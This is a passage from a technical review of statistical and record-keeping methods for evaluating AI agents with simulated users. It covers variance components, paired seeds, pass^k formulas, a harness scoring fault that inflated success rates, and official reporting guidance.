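Since the rules determine the move, it should matter less which language model does the rest. Chen and colleagues tried three different models in that role on 100 scenarios. The pass rate of each of four target models changed by at most 4 points, and their ranking stayed the same. GPT-4o's score on τ-bench differed by 8.9 points between two simulated users. The benchmarks are too different for a strict comparison, but the smaller change is consistent with a more restricted user.

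The decision trees in EVA-Bench, the test of voice agents, have the same purpose. A tree might have the caller accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and refuse it otherwise. The caller can then respond to whatever the agent offers, and each scenario still has only one correct final database state.

Evaluators can also fix the model that plays the user. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and keep a copy. An evaluator who records the exact version can run the same simulated user years later. EVA-Bench's simulated caller runs on a commercial service with GPT-5.1 as its language model, so its availability depends on both the service's provider and OpenAI.

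Agents tested with the same simulator can still get different tasks. Each ToolTurns conversation begins with a fixed, vague request, such as asking when the big game is. The simulated user supplies the missing details when the agent asks, then makes up two follow-up requests based on the conversation. Two-thirds of the 7,860 requests each agent handles can therefore differ from those other agents get. All nine agents scored lower on the follow-ups than on the first request, but a difference between two agents' follow-up scores could partly reflect one of them getting harder requests.

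### Discarding faulty conversations

Even a restricted simulated user makes mistakes, so EVA-Bench's harness discards faulty conversations and reruns those scenarios. Ordinary code first checks that each call ended properly. One judge then checks the caller's behaviour for errors, and another checks its speech. Across four voice agents, Bogavelli and colleagues had to regenerate 12.0% of trials, almost always because of the caller's behaviour.

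In 63.9% of 714 conversations where the judge found errors by the simulated caller, the caller ended the call too early, for example by giving the agent a piece of information and hanging up before the agent could use it. The caller departed from its decision tree in 52.9% and failed to give necessary information in 28.6%. Many conversations had more than one error. Most of these errors would make an agent fail through no fault of its own, so scoring the conversations would be unfair.

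Discarding conversations that contain caller errors does not bias the agent's score if the errors are unrelated to the agent's performance. But some agents may provoke more errors than others. For example, the caller has instructions to hang up when the agent says goodbye, so an agent that sounds as if it is finishing before it has acted may cause more premature endings. If the agent would also have handled these conversations badly, discarding them raises its score.

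For example, suppose a target model asks a confusing question in 30% of its conversations. With a faultless user, it would pass 40% of those and 70% of the others, for an overall score of 61%. Now suppose that the simulated user makes an error in half of the confusing conversations and in 5% of the others, and that the harness replaces all the faulty ones. The share of passes among the conversations it keeps is

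$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.4 + 0.665 \times 0.7}{0.15 + 0.665} \approx 0.645,$$

which is 3.5 points too high. A rival that never asks confusing questions gets no such bonus. Keeping the faulty conversations and counting them as failures would be worse, because the score would fall to about 53%.

The size of the bias depends on each agent's discard rate, so an average over four agents doesn't show how large it is for any one of them. If a share $d$ of first attempts was faulty and the remaining conversations pass at a rate $s$, the score with a faultless simulated user lies between $(1-d)s$ and $(1-d)s + d$. With $d = 0.12$ and $s = 0.5$, that is 44% to 56%. The extremes are unlikely, but a small score gap between two agents with very different discard rates needs a closer look. Rerunning a scenario is still better than dropping it, because it keeps the mix of scenarios the same for every agent.

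Another option is to repair a faulty message before the target model sees it. In ToolTurns, a model can check each user message for 11 kinds of fault and rewrite it if necessary. In a test, it rewrote 536 of 1,272 messages, and a separate set of fixed rules detected 41.2% fewer faults in the rewritten versions than in the originals. In a blind comparison of 120 pairs, people preferred the rewritten message in 63.3%. Many faults remain, but Gholami and colleagues don't have to select conversations by their outcomes.

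### Labels from finished conversations

Some simulators build the same kind of hindsight into the user. An evaluator who wants to test an agent with frustrated customers may have many records of real ones. In a common method, a language model reads each finished conversation and gives it a label, such as "easily frustrated". A simulator then learns to write the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far. For a test, the evaluator chooses a label that stays the same throughout the conversation.

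Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controllable User Simulation* that this method simulates users incorrectly even if the simulator learns perfectly. The customers in the records may have become frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful. In that case, the label partly reflects that agent's behavior, and the simulator may write angry messages to a new agent that has made no mistakes.

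In the paper's simplest example, a user makes a vague request and the agent recommends one of two items. Users buy item 1 in 80% of the conversations where it is recommended, and item 0 in 20%. The old agent recommended each item equally often, so half of the recorded conversations are labeled "purchase". A new agent always recommends item 1 and should therefore sell to 80% of users. But if the simulator assigns labels in the old proportions and writes messages to match, simulated users buy only half the time, whatever the agent recommends, and the evaluation can't show that the new agent is better.

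To state this generally, let $z$ be the label, $h_t$ the conversation before turn $t$, $u_t$ the user's message and $a_t$ the agent's reply. Let $P_b$ be a probability under the old agent. The simulator gets the probability of a conversation wrong by the factor

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_b(z \mid h_t, u_t)}{P_b(z \mid h_t, u_t, a_t)},$$

averaged over the labels that the conversation could receive. In the example, the factor for a sale of item 1 is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, which turns the true 80% into 50%. The factor is 1 if the agent's replies tell us nothing about the label. That is the case for any trait the evaluator sets before the conversation starts, so the result is no objection to instructions like those in τ-bench.

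A second theorem deals with longer conversations. At each turn, take the probability that a real user with the given label would write a certain message to the new agent, and divide it by the simulator's probability of writing it. A perfect simulator always gives 1. Let $W$ be the product of these ratios over $T$ turns. If the variance of the ratio is at least $\eta$ at every turn, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(W) \ge (1+\eta)^T - 1.$$

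With $\eta = 0.1$, the minimum is 0.21 after two turns and 0.61 after five, so the mismatch between simulated and real users compounds as the conversation continues.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend updating the user's state at every turn instead. Before writing each message, the simulator estimates the user's mood and immediate aim from the conversation so far. The state can't contain information about replies the agent hasn't given yet, so the factor in the first theorem is again 1.

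Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this on conversations about buying shoes. They trained the simulators on real users' conversations with nine agents, then had the simulators talk to four other agents. As a rough substitute for $W$, they measured the variance between conversations in the total number of words the user wrote. The table gives this variance as a multiple of the variance among real users.

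| What guides the simulated user | Two turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 1.76 | 4.89 |
| State updated at every turn | 1.14 | 1.35 |
| State updated at every turn, plus the agent's instructions | 1.03 | 1.02 |

At five turns, the standard deviation was about 31 words among real users, 69 among simulated users with a fixed label, and 36 among simulated users with a state that changed at every turn.

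These figures combine four agents, and the fixed label affected them differently. Real users wrote about 39 words in total to a long-winded agent and 40 to a very terse one, while the simulator with a fixed label wrote 28 and 92. These errors are an example of the $\gamma$ terms from the previous section, so giving both agents the same label doesn't cancel them. But the experiment measured the length of the user's messages, so it doesn't show how much an agent's score would change.

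The setup in the third row of the table comes closest to real users, but it requires the evaluator to tell the simulator about each agent. The simulated user's instructions then differ between target models, which is a drawback when comparing them. Updating the state without that information avoids the problem and still removes most of the excess variance.

A fixed label can force every simulated customer to end up frustrated. If the customer's state changes at every turn instead, the evaluator can set the initial mood and how quickly the customer loses patience, but whether the customer becomes frustrated depends on the agent.

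## Repeated runs and paired comparisons

Conversations from the same scenario differ even when an evaluator tightly controls the simulated user, so a single run may score high or low by chance. An evaluator can reduce this uncertainty by adding scenarios, running each scenario several times, or having the judge score each rollout several times. How much each option helps depends on where the variation comes from.

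Let $S$, $R$ and $J$ be the scenario, rollout and judge components of the variance in one target model's scores. With $n$ scenarios, $k$ rollouts of each scenario and $m$ judgments of each rollout, the standard error of the suite's mean is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{n} + \frac{R}{nk} + \frac{J}{nkm}}.$$

Extra judgments shrink only the judge term. Extra rollouts shrink the rollout and judge terms, and extra scenarios shrink all three.

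The table compares four designs for an invented test that is scored from 0 to 1 and has $S = 0.04$, $R = 0.13$ and $J = 0.03$. Standard errors are in percentage points, and the last column leaves out the scenario component.

| Design | Rollouts | Judgments | Standard error | Without $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, run once, judged once | 100 | 100 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 scenarios, run once, judged five times | 100 | 500 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
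| 100 scenarios, run five times, judged once | 500 | 500 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 500 scenarios, run once, judged once | 500 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Judging every rollout five times reduces the variance slightly, because the judge contributes only 15% of it. Running five rollouts per scenario reduces it much more, and using 500 different scenarios reduces it most.

The last column applies to comparing two target models on the same scenarios if a hard scenario lowers both models' scores by the same amount. The scenario component then cancels out of the gap between the models, and only the total number of rollouts matters. The last two designs therefore both give 1.8 points per model, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.5 points. If each model had its own scenarios, the standard error of the gap would be 3.8 points with 100 scenarios run five times each and 2.8 points with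 500 scenarios run once.

### When shared scenarios cancel only in part

In EVA-Bench, some scenarios were unusually hard for one agent in particular. To allow for this, split $S$ into the difficulty that both models share, which cancels, and an interaction component $I$, which doesn't. The variance of the gap becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{2}{n}\left(I + \frac{R}{k} + \frac{J}{km}\right).$$

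If half of $S$ in the invented example is interaction, the standard errors are no longer equal. The standard error per model is 2.3 points for 100 scenarios run five times and 1.9 points for 500 scenarios run once.

Bogavelli and colleagues estimated both parts for four voice agents. On task completion in the airline scenarios, shared difficulty accounted for 27.3% of the variance, interaction for 11.5%, differences between repeated trials for 57.9% and differences between the agents' averages for the remaining 3.3%. About 70% of the scenario component would therefore cancel when two agents face the same scenarios. On conciseness in the same scenarios, shared difficulty accounted for 7.7% and interaction for 17.2%, so only about 31% would cancel, perhaps because a scenario that needs a long explanation from one agent doesn't need one from another.

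Sharing scenarios helps more when each scenario has several rollouts. For airline task completion with one rollout per scenario, sharing would cut the variance of the gap by $27.3/(27.3 + 11.5 + 57.9)$, or 28%. With five rollouts, the reduction would be 54%, because the trial variance falls to a fifth.

### Estimating the components

An evaluator can estimate the components from a pilot study that runs each scenario more than once and has the judge score each rollout more than once. Suppose a pilot has three rollouts per scenario and two judgments per rollout. The average variance between judgments of the same rollout, say 0.03, estimates $J$.

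Next, the evaluator averages the two judgments of each rollout and calculates the variance between rollouts of the same scenario. If this variance is 0.145, it includes half of $J$, so the estimate of $R$ is $0.145 - 0.03/2 = 0.13$. Finally, the evaluator averages all the judgments within each scenario and calculates the variance between scenarios. If that is 0.088, it includes a third of the 0.145, so the estimate of $S$ is $0.088 - 0.145/3 \approx 0.04$.

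Evaluators usually fit a mixed-effects model, which handles missing rollouts and unequal numbers of repeats. It combines *fixed effects*, for conditions whose individual averages matter, with *random effects*, for things the evaluator treats as a sample from a larger population. Bogavelli and colleagues fitted one for each agent and measure, with three business domains (airline bookings, human resources and IT support) as fixed effects and scenarios, trials and judgments as random effects. Their scenario component therefore describes variation among scenarios within those domains. It can't show how much an agent's score would change in a fourth domain, such as banking.

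A model can separate two sources of variation only if the data include repeated measurements of one with the other held constant. With one judgment per rollout, the rollout component $R$ and the judgment component $J$ cannot be estimated separately. This is not a problem if the final evaluation will also use one judgment per rollout, because the formula then needs only their sum. If there is also only one rollout per scenario, the scenario component cannot be separated from the other two.

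To estimate the interaction, the evaluator needs a *crossed* design, in which every target model faces every scenario. Simulated users can be crossed too. If each of three simulated users plays every scenario with every target model, the evaluator can estimate how much the choice of user shifts all the scores and how much it favours particular models. But the number of conversations grows quickly. Four target models, three users, 50 scenarios and two rollouts make 1,200 conversations. Even then, the estimate of the variance between users comes from only three users and will be very uncertain.

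Researchers in educational testing face a similar problem when several examiners mark several essays by each student. In their framework, *generalizability theory*, a first study estimates the variance components, and a second uses them to predict the precision of other designs. The table of four designs above shows predictions of this kind.

### Rollouts from one scenario are not independent

A common mistake is to treat 100 scenarios with five rollouts each as 500 independent results. In the invented example, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.20/500}$, or 2.0 points, instead of the correct 2.7. Five rollouts of an unusually easy scenario all tend to score high, so they provide less information about the target model's general ability than one rollout of each of five different scenarios would.

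The correlation between two rollouts of the same scenario is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+R+J},$$

which is 0.2 here. With $k$ rollouts per scenario, the true variance of the mean is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times the naive one. For five rollouts the factor is 1.8, so the 500 rollouts are worth about 278 independent ones.

The naive standard error causes more false alarms as the number of rollouts per scenario grows. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model's score differs from a fixed value, and the model's true average equals that value. The usual 5% test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With the naive standard error, it would do so about 14% of the time with five rollouts per scenario and about 37% of the time with 20.

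To compare two models without this mistake, an evaluator can average each model's rollouts within each scenario and take the difference between the two averages. The standard error of the overall gap is the standard deviation of these per-scenario differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This calculation includes the interaction without requiring a mixed-effects model. If the claim is only about these scenarios, the evaluator can ignore the variation between them and use only the variation between rollouts.

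Results from the same run can also be related. In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) tested how an agent should decide when to recheck stored facts about a changing world. One of their comparisons had 1,016 matched pairs of cases, but the pairs came from only 11 random seeds. They warn that counting the pairs as independent would inflate the sample size, so they used the seed as the unit of analysis.

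In a test with generated scenarios, the choice of suite can add variation as the seed does, because a whole suite may be milder or more severe than average. Suppose this variation between suites has a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error for one suite of 500 scenarios then rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and making the suite larger can't bring it below 2. Five separately generated suites of 100 scenarios each would have a standard error of about 2.2 points with the same number of rollouts.

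### Choosing the number of runs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can decide how large a difference is worth detecting and calculate how much data that takes. A common standard is 80% power, meaning a real difference of the chosen size will pass the 5% significance test four times out of five. For this, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the power.

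For complete runs of a fixed benchmark, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the difference to detect. The number of runs per agent is then

$$\frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues used this kind of calculation for SWE-bench Verified. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 9 runs per agent to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. At 1.8 points, the largest standard deviation they observed, the evaluator needs 13 and 51 runs. Detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many runs.

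According to the same calculation, two runs per agent are enough to detect a 5-point gain when $\sigma$ is 1.5 points, but only if the evaluator already knows $\sigma$. An evaluator who has to estimate it from the four runs must replace 1.96 with 4.30 in the significance test, and the power will be well below 80%. All these numbers account only for variation between runs of the same 500 tasks, not for the choice of tasks.

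For a test with a simulated user, the evaluator can apply the same rule using the variance of the gap. To detect a 5-point gap in the invented example, the standard error of the gap must be at most $5/2.8$, or about 1.8 points. If the scenario component of the variance cancels completely, each model needs about 1,000 rollouts, such as 100 scenarios run ten times each.

If half of the scenario component is interaction, however, 100 scenarios are too few regardless of the number of rollouts, because the interaction alone gives the gap a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02/100}$, or 2.0 points. The evaluator needs at least 126 scenarios even with unlimited rollouts. More realistic options are about 330 scenarios run five times each or about 1,130 run once.

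Which option is cheaper depends on how much work goes into a scenario. Let $c_s$ be the cost of a scenario and $c_r$ the cost of a rollout, including one judgment. Comparing two models costs $n(c_s + 2kc_r)$, and for a fixed budget the variance of the gap is smallest when

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{c_s}{2c_r} \times \frac{R+J}{I}}.$$

With $R + J = 0.16$ and $I = 0.02$, the best number of rollouts per scenario is two if a scenario costs as much as a rollout, which might be realistic when a language model writes the scenarios. If a scenario costs 20 times as much, the best number is about nine. τ-bench is closer to this case, since people wrote and repeatedly corrected its instructions.

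Evaluators sometimes use existing trials to judge whether they have run enough, which can make results look too stable. Bogavelli and colleagues had five trials of each scenario. They repeatedly drew one to four of them at random and measured how much an agent's score varied. For task completion, the range containing 95% of the draws was typically 8.5 points wide with one trial and 3.4 with three. With five trials it was zero, because there is only one way to choose all five.

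The other ranges are too narrow for the same reason. Two draws of three trials from a set of five must share at least one trial, whereas two fresh sets of three would share none. The standard correction for drawing from a small set divides the width by $\sqrt{1-k/5}$. This gives about 5.5 points for three fresh trials and 4.2 for five. Bogavelli and colleagues used their analysis to justify three trials in experiments with accents and background noise. Those experiments had 90 scenarios instead of 213, which widens the range for three trials to about 8.4 points. Three trials are still enough to detect the larger differences between agents, but the margin is smaller than the original 3.4-point range suggests.

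### Shared random seeds

Two models can share random numbers as well as scenarios. An evaluator gives both models the same random seed, hoping that a lucky or unlucky draw will affect both scores in the same way. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the scores of A and B under one seed. Over $n$ seeds, the variance of the average gap is

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}} = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}} - \frac{2}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(Y_A, Y_B).$$

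The formula for paired tasks also applies to shared seeds. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, sharing seeds multiplies the variance of the difference between them by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.9, sharing seeds makes the comparison as precise as ten times as many runs with separate seeds. A correlation of zero doesn't help, and a negative correlation makes the comparison less precise.

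Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in an economic simulation with 100 households and a government that learns a tax policy. He compared governments that could pay a universal basic income with governments that couldn't, using the same 22 seeds for both, for a total of 44 runs. The correlation between the two results from each seed ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured.

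For governments that pursued both economic output and equality, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.052) on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they had separate seeds, the interval was more than four times as wide and included zero, running from a reduction of 0.097 to an increase of 0.018.

The correlation was probably high because the seed had a lasting effect. Sharma suggests that training from a given seed tends to settle into the same broad type of tax policy with or without basic income. He found that the difference in average economic output between two governments with the same seed was typically less than 15% of the variation between seeds.

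In many simulations, a shared seed keeps two runs comparable only at first. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in disease models that follow each simulated person through infections, births and deaths. Most such programs take all their random numbers from one sequence. If only one of two simulations includes a vaccine, the vaccine may cause that simulation to use an additional random number, which shifts every later number to a different purpose. A number that would have decided whether one person catches the disease may now decide how long another person is ill. As a result, a useful vaccine can even appear to increase the number of infections.

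Klein and colleagues solve this by tying each random number to an event. Each type of decision, such as whether a person becomes infected, has its own sequence of random numbers, and the program moves every sequence to a new position at each time step. Each person also has a fixed place in each sequence. The random number used to determine whether a given person becomes infected on a given day is therefore the same in both simulations, whatever has happened to everyone else. Newborns get a place that depends on a parent's, so an extra birth doesn't shift the numbers for other people. In some applications, the method reduced the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

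A conversation between two language models has the same problem, and event-based random numbers solve only part of it. If two target models are tested on the same scenario with the same seed for the simulated user, the user's opening message will be identical, provided the software reproduces its outputs exactly. The target models then give different replies, which may also differ in length. If the user and the target model draw from one sequence of random numbers, the numbers used for the user's next message no longer match between the two conversations.

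The harness could restart the sequence of random numbers at every user turn, so that the fortieth word of the third message always gets the same number. But this number is used to choose among the words that are likely at that point, and those depend on the conversation so far. The fortieth word might be part of an order number in one conversation and part of a complaint in the other. Once the conversations differ, the matched number no longer determines the same thing in both, as it does in two simulations of a disease model.

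Even two runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified typically diverged within the first 1% of the transcript. The savings that Sharma and Klein and colleagues report are therefore weak evidence of how much shared seeds would help with a simulated user, since neither study used language models as users. An evaluator can measure the benefit by running two target models with shared seeds and checking whether their scores are correlated within each scenario. If the correlation is only 0.1 in the invented example and the scenario and judge components behave as before, sharing seeds reduces the variance of the gap by about 8%.

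Event-based random numbers should work better for decisions that the harness makes outside the language model. In the Yusuf Rossi conversation, for example, the harness could draw a number in advance to decide whether the customer mentions both items at once, and could also decide after each reply whether the customer loses patience. Suppose the chance of losing patience is 30% after model A's reply and 50% after model B's, and both use the same random number between 0 and 1. At 0.2 the customer loses patience with both models, at 0.4 only with B, and at 0.7 with neither. The variance of the difference between the two outcomes is 0.16, compared with 0.46 for separate random numbers. The language model would still choose the wording, so only part of the rollout component would shrink.

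If a harness uses one seed for every rollout of a scenario and the software is fully deterministic, five rollouts will produce the same conversation five times. The two models being compared should therefore use the same list of seeds, with a different seed for each rollout.

### What pass^k measures when the user varies

Repeated runs also let evaluators estimate pass^k, the probability of success in all $k$ attempts at the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 with the nano-agent scaffold solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt and had a pass^5 of 49.1%. Only the agent and the software around it varied between attempts, so the drop shows how consistent this agent is. In a test with a simulated user, the user also varies, so pass^k measures the combined reliability of the target model and the user.

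Suppose that in one scenario the simulated user mentions both items at once in half of the conversations. Agent P always succeeds when the user does this and always fails when the user doesn't. Agent Q succeeds half the time whatever the user does. Both agents have a pass^4 of $0.5^4$, or about 6%, but P needs to get better at handling users who don't mention both items at once, while Q needs to become more consistent with every user.

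An evaluator can tell them apart by fixing the user's choice and repeating the conversation four times for each version. P then succeeds in all four attempts with one version and in none with the other, for an average of 50%. Q still averages about 6%. A company with many customers may care most about the combined figure, because its customers will vary too, but an engineer who wants to improve the agent needs the separate figures.

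Mistakes by the simulated user lower pass^k more than they lower the single-attempt score. If these mistakes cause 5% of conversations to fail, an agent that never fails otherwise scores 95% on a single attempt, but its pass^8 is only $0.95^8$, or 66%. A low pass^k is therefore weak evidence of an unreliable agent unless the evaluator has checked the failed conversations for mistakes by the simulated user.

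Papers also calculate pass^k differently. Yao and colleagues count the sets of $k$ attempts in which every attempt succeeded, which gives the right answer on average. Bogavelli and colleagues instead take the share of attempts that passed in each scenario, raise it to the power $k$ and average the results. With five attempts and $k = 5$, a scenario that passed four times contributes zero under the first method and $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, under the second. If the true chance of success is 50%, the probability of five successes in a row is about 3%, but the second method gives 11% on average. EVA-Bench's pass^5 figures are therefore likely to be too high, and they aren't directly comparable with figures from τ-bench or SWE-bench Verified.

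## Records that allow a score to be recomputed

τ-bench and EVA-Bench calculate pass^k with different formulas, but a reader who has the outcome of every attempt can apply one formula to both. A reader who has only the published pass^5 can't.

### A recipe or the frozen material

An evaluator can publish a *recipe* (the settings for generating new scenarios and conversations), such as Bloom's seed configuration. The evaluator can also publish the *frozen material* from the original run: the scenarios, the transcripts with every tool call and result, and the judge's outputs.

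A recipe works with any new target model, but it depends on the other models specified in it. If a company withdraws one of them, or changes it without changing its name, the recipe produces a different test. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, recommends releasing frozen inputs for this reason.

Anyone can score frozen transcripts again with another judge or a corrected rule. Evaluators can't use them to test a new target model, because the user's messages respond to what the old model wrote. They can test a new model with frozen scenarios if they still have the same simulated user to hold the new conversations. The table lists the records that each purpose requires.

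| Purpose | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Check a conclusion by recalculating a gap, its standard error or pass^k | The result of every attempt, labelled by scenario, target model and run |
| Score the old conversations again | All transcripts, tool calls and tool results, the starting database, and the judge's prompt, version and outputs |
| Get the same expected score from new conversations, or test another target model | The scenarios, the prompt and exact model version for every role, sampling settings, turn limit, stopping and discard rules, tools, scoring rule and harness version |
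| Generate a new suite of the same kind | The seed configuration, the prompts and exact model versions for writing scenarios, and everything in the row above except the old scenarios |
| Get the same transcript word for word | The scenarios and everything needed to run them, plus the models' parameters, the random seeds, and the same hardware and deterministic software |

A record of the exact model version includes the provider that runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that two providers can offer the same model with different input length limits or rounding, which can materially change its abilities.

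The prompts include everything the target model reads, even its error messages. Chen translated parts of τ-bench's retail test into Chinese. When only the tool descriptions were in Chinese, one agent's success rate was 9.6 points higher than with everything in English (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 14.2). The English runs took place at least a day earlier, and the provider offered no fixed model versions, so Chen can't rule out that a model changed in between. Evaluators should therefore also record the dates of their runs.

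Rules for discarding and repeating conversations also affect the score. Harness Lab, a program built by Vaghasiya and colleagues, can rerun failed cases and merge the new results into the total. This is reasonable when a case failed because a server was down. But if an evaluator reran every failure once, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would score 84% on average. Readers can detect this inflation only if the evaluator keeps the first attempts and gives a reason for each rerun.

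### A scoring fault in 4,320 conversations

Chen's main experiment tested whether the simulated user's language matters. Four agents handled 30 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with six different models playing the customer in English and in Chinese. Running each combination three times produced 4,320 conversations. Chen's harness marked 94.3% of them as successful.

When a conversation ends, τ-bench's reward function computes a hash of the database, a short code that identifies its contents. It then resets the database, makes the task's annotated changes and computes a second hash. The database check passes if the two hashes match. This verdict is correct, but the function leaves the database with the annotated changes instead of those made during the conversation.

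τ-bench's own runner takes the verdict and doesn't read the database again, so the fault doesn't affect it. Chen makes no claim that the runner inflates success rates. Chen's separate harness, however, scored each conversation after it had ended, when the database already contained the solution. It was comparing the solution with itself. An agent that did nothing except say goodbye would have passed the database check.

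The harness recorded only 126 database failures. The fault didn't affect the 137 conversations that reached the step limit, so all 126 failures could have come from those, and the check may have caught no mistakes in the rest.

Chen couldn't regenerate the conversations, because the provider offered neither fixed model versions nor a working random seed. But the records included every tool call, so Chen repeated those calls on a clean copy of the database and compared the final state with the correct one. Neither step requires a language model. The replay reproduced all 33,402 recorded tool results character for character. It also gave the original verdicts for the 137 conversations that the fault hadn't affected.

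Database passes fell from 4,194 to 2,883. The overall success rate, which also depends on whether the agent gave the customer any required information, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The result changed from success to failure in 1,244 conversations and from failure to success in none.

| Agent | Original success rate (%) | Corrected success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0 | 64.4 |
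| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6 | 52.5 |

The correction moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third and put Qwen3.7-Plus first, but neither set of results has a clear winner. DeepSeek's original lead was only 0.3 points, and Qwen3.7-Plus's corrected lead over Qwen3.8-Max is 1.2 points, with a confidence interval from about −4 to 6. The evidence that both Qwen models are ahead of DeepSeek on this test is stronger. Qwen3.7-Plus leads DeepSeek by 8.8 points (2.0 to 15.6), and Qwen3.8-Max leads it by 7.6 (0.5 to 14.7). These results cover 30 tasks and one provider.

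Repeating the experiment would have reproduced the error, but a few simple tests would have exposed it. For example, an evaluator can score one finished conversation twice and check that the verdicts agree, or confirm that an agent that does nothing fails a task that requires a change. Chen put together eight checks of this kind and tried them on deliberately broken scoring code. They caught 54 of the 57 broken versions that behaved measurably differently from the original. All three misses were the same fault in different settings. Chen also wrote the faults, so the checks may do less well on unfamiliar ones.

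Chen has published the original and corrected results of every conversation, so readers can recompute the paper's figures without calling a model. But the transcripts released with the paper have a placeholder instead of the simulated customers' messages, so readers can't use those transcripts to check whether the customers followed their instructions.

### How much of a score the records support

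Chen could correct the score because the tool calls had survived. For benchmarks with less complete records, Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, propose reporting a range. They compare each completed run with a checklist drawn from the benchmark's own definition of success. The stored evidence either supports success, contradicts it, or is insufficient to decide. If $P$ of $N$ runs have evidence of success and $U$ are undecided, the range is

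$$\left[\frac{P}{N},\ \frac{P+U}{N}\right].$$

Suppose an agent has to cancel an order in each of 50 conversations, and the harness reports 40 successes, or 80%. The saved databases show that the order was cancelled in 33 conversations and not cancelled in 9. The other 8 databases are missing, so the recomputed score could be anywhere from 33/50 to 41/50, or 66% to 82%. Now suppose a second agent has complete records, which confirm its reported score of 74%. The first agent's reported score is 6 points higher, but its records are compatible with anything from 8 points lower to 8 points higher.

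*AgentEval* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind such a range. Every run must have a definite outcome, and the labels for the decided runs must be correct. The undecided runs don't have to resemble the others, because the range covers all combinations of their outcomes, from every run failing to every run succeeding. If the evaluator knows that some of these combinations are impossible, the true range may be narrower.

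This range leaves out variation between runs and from the choice of tasks, so it isn't a confidence interval. An evaluation with ten conversations and perfect records has a range of zero width, no matter how unreliable its score is.

Gao and Zhou applied the method to five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Reported score (%) | Range the records support (%) | Undecided runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
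| AndroidWorld | Phone apps | 61.0 | 15.9–65.9 | 50.0 |
| AgentDojo | Office and banking tasks under attack | 80.7 | 63.7–80.3 | 16.7 |
| τ³-bench retail | Customer service | 77.0 | 70.7–71.0 | 0.3 |
| AppWorld | Everyday apps | 73.3 | 73.3–73.3 | 0.0 |
| MiniWoB | Small web tasks | 40.0 | 39.3–39.3 | 0.0 |

The range of possible scores for AndroidWorld is wide because many records lack the phone's final state, and better records would narrow it. In the retail test of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the records are almost complete and leave only one run in 300 undecided. But τ³-bench needs better scoring, because the reward disagreed with the recorded actions in 24 runs and the whole range lies about 6 points below the reported score.

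AppWorld's records fully support its score, but Chen couldn't apply the eight checks to it because some checks require the correct final state of a task. An outside program can't reconstruct that state from AppWorld's logs. So records can be enough to confirm a score but not to test the code that produced it.

People can also review complete records by hand. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts read 496 runs from four families of tool-use benchmarks, including the messages, tool results and changes to the environment. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 runs (18.5%). The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run, which is practical for a sample but slow for thousands of conversations.

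The choice of sample limits which errors a review can find. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines 150 stored runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Such a sample can reveal successes that were wrongly scored as failures. It would have missed Chen's fault, which only caused failures to be scored as successes.

### Official guidance on reporting

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), the draft emphasises documenting settings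 such as temperature and reasoning effort, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget for an agent.

The international network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on this draft in its July guidance. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the target model and the judge, and to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings. It also asks them to label each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or the final test. Without such labels, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator ran the test several times and reported the best result.

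These records would cover most needs for a fixed benchmark. But the guidance formally excludes tests of agents, such as τ-bench, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as Bloom. The network says that many of the practices also apply to agents, but its list of records includes nothing about a simulated user. An evaluator could follow the list without recording which model played the customer, unless they counted it among the "relevant protocol settings".

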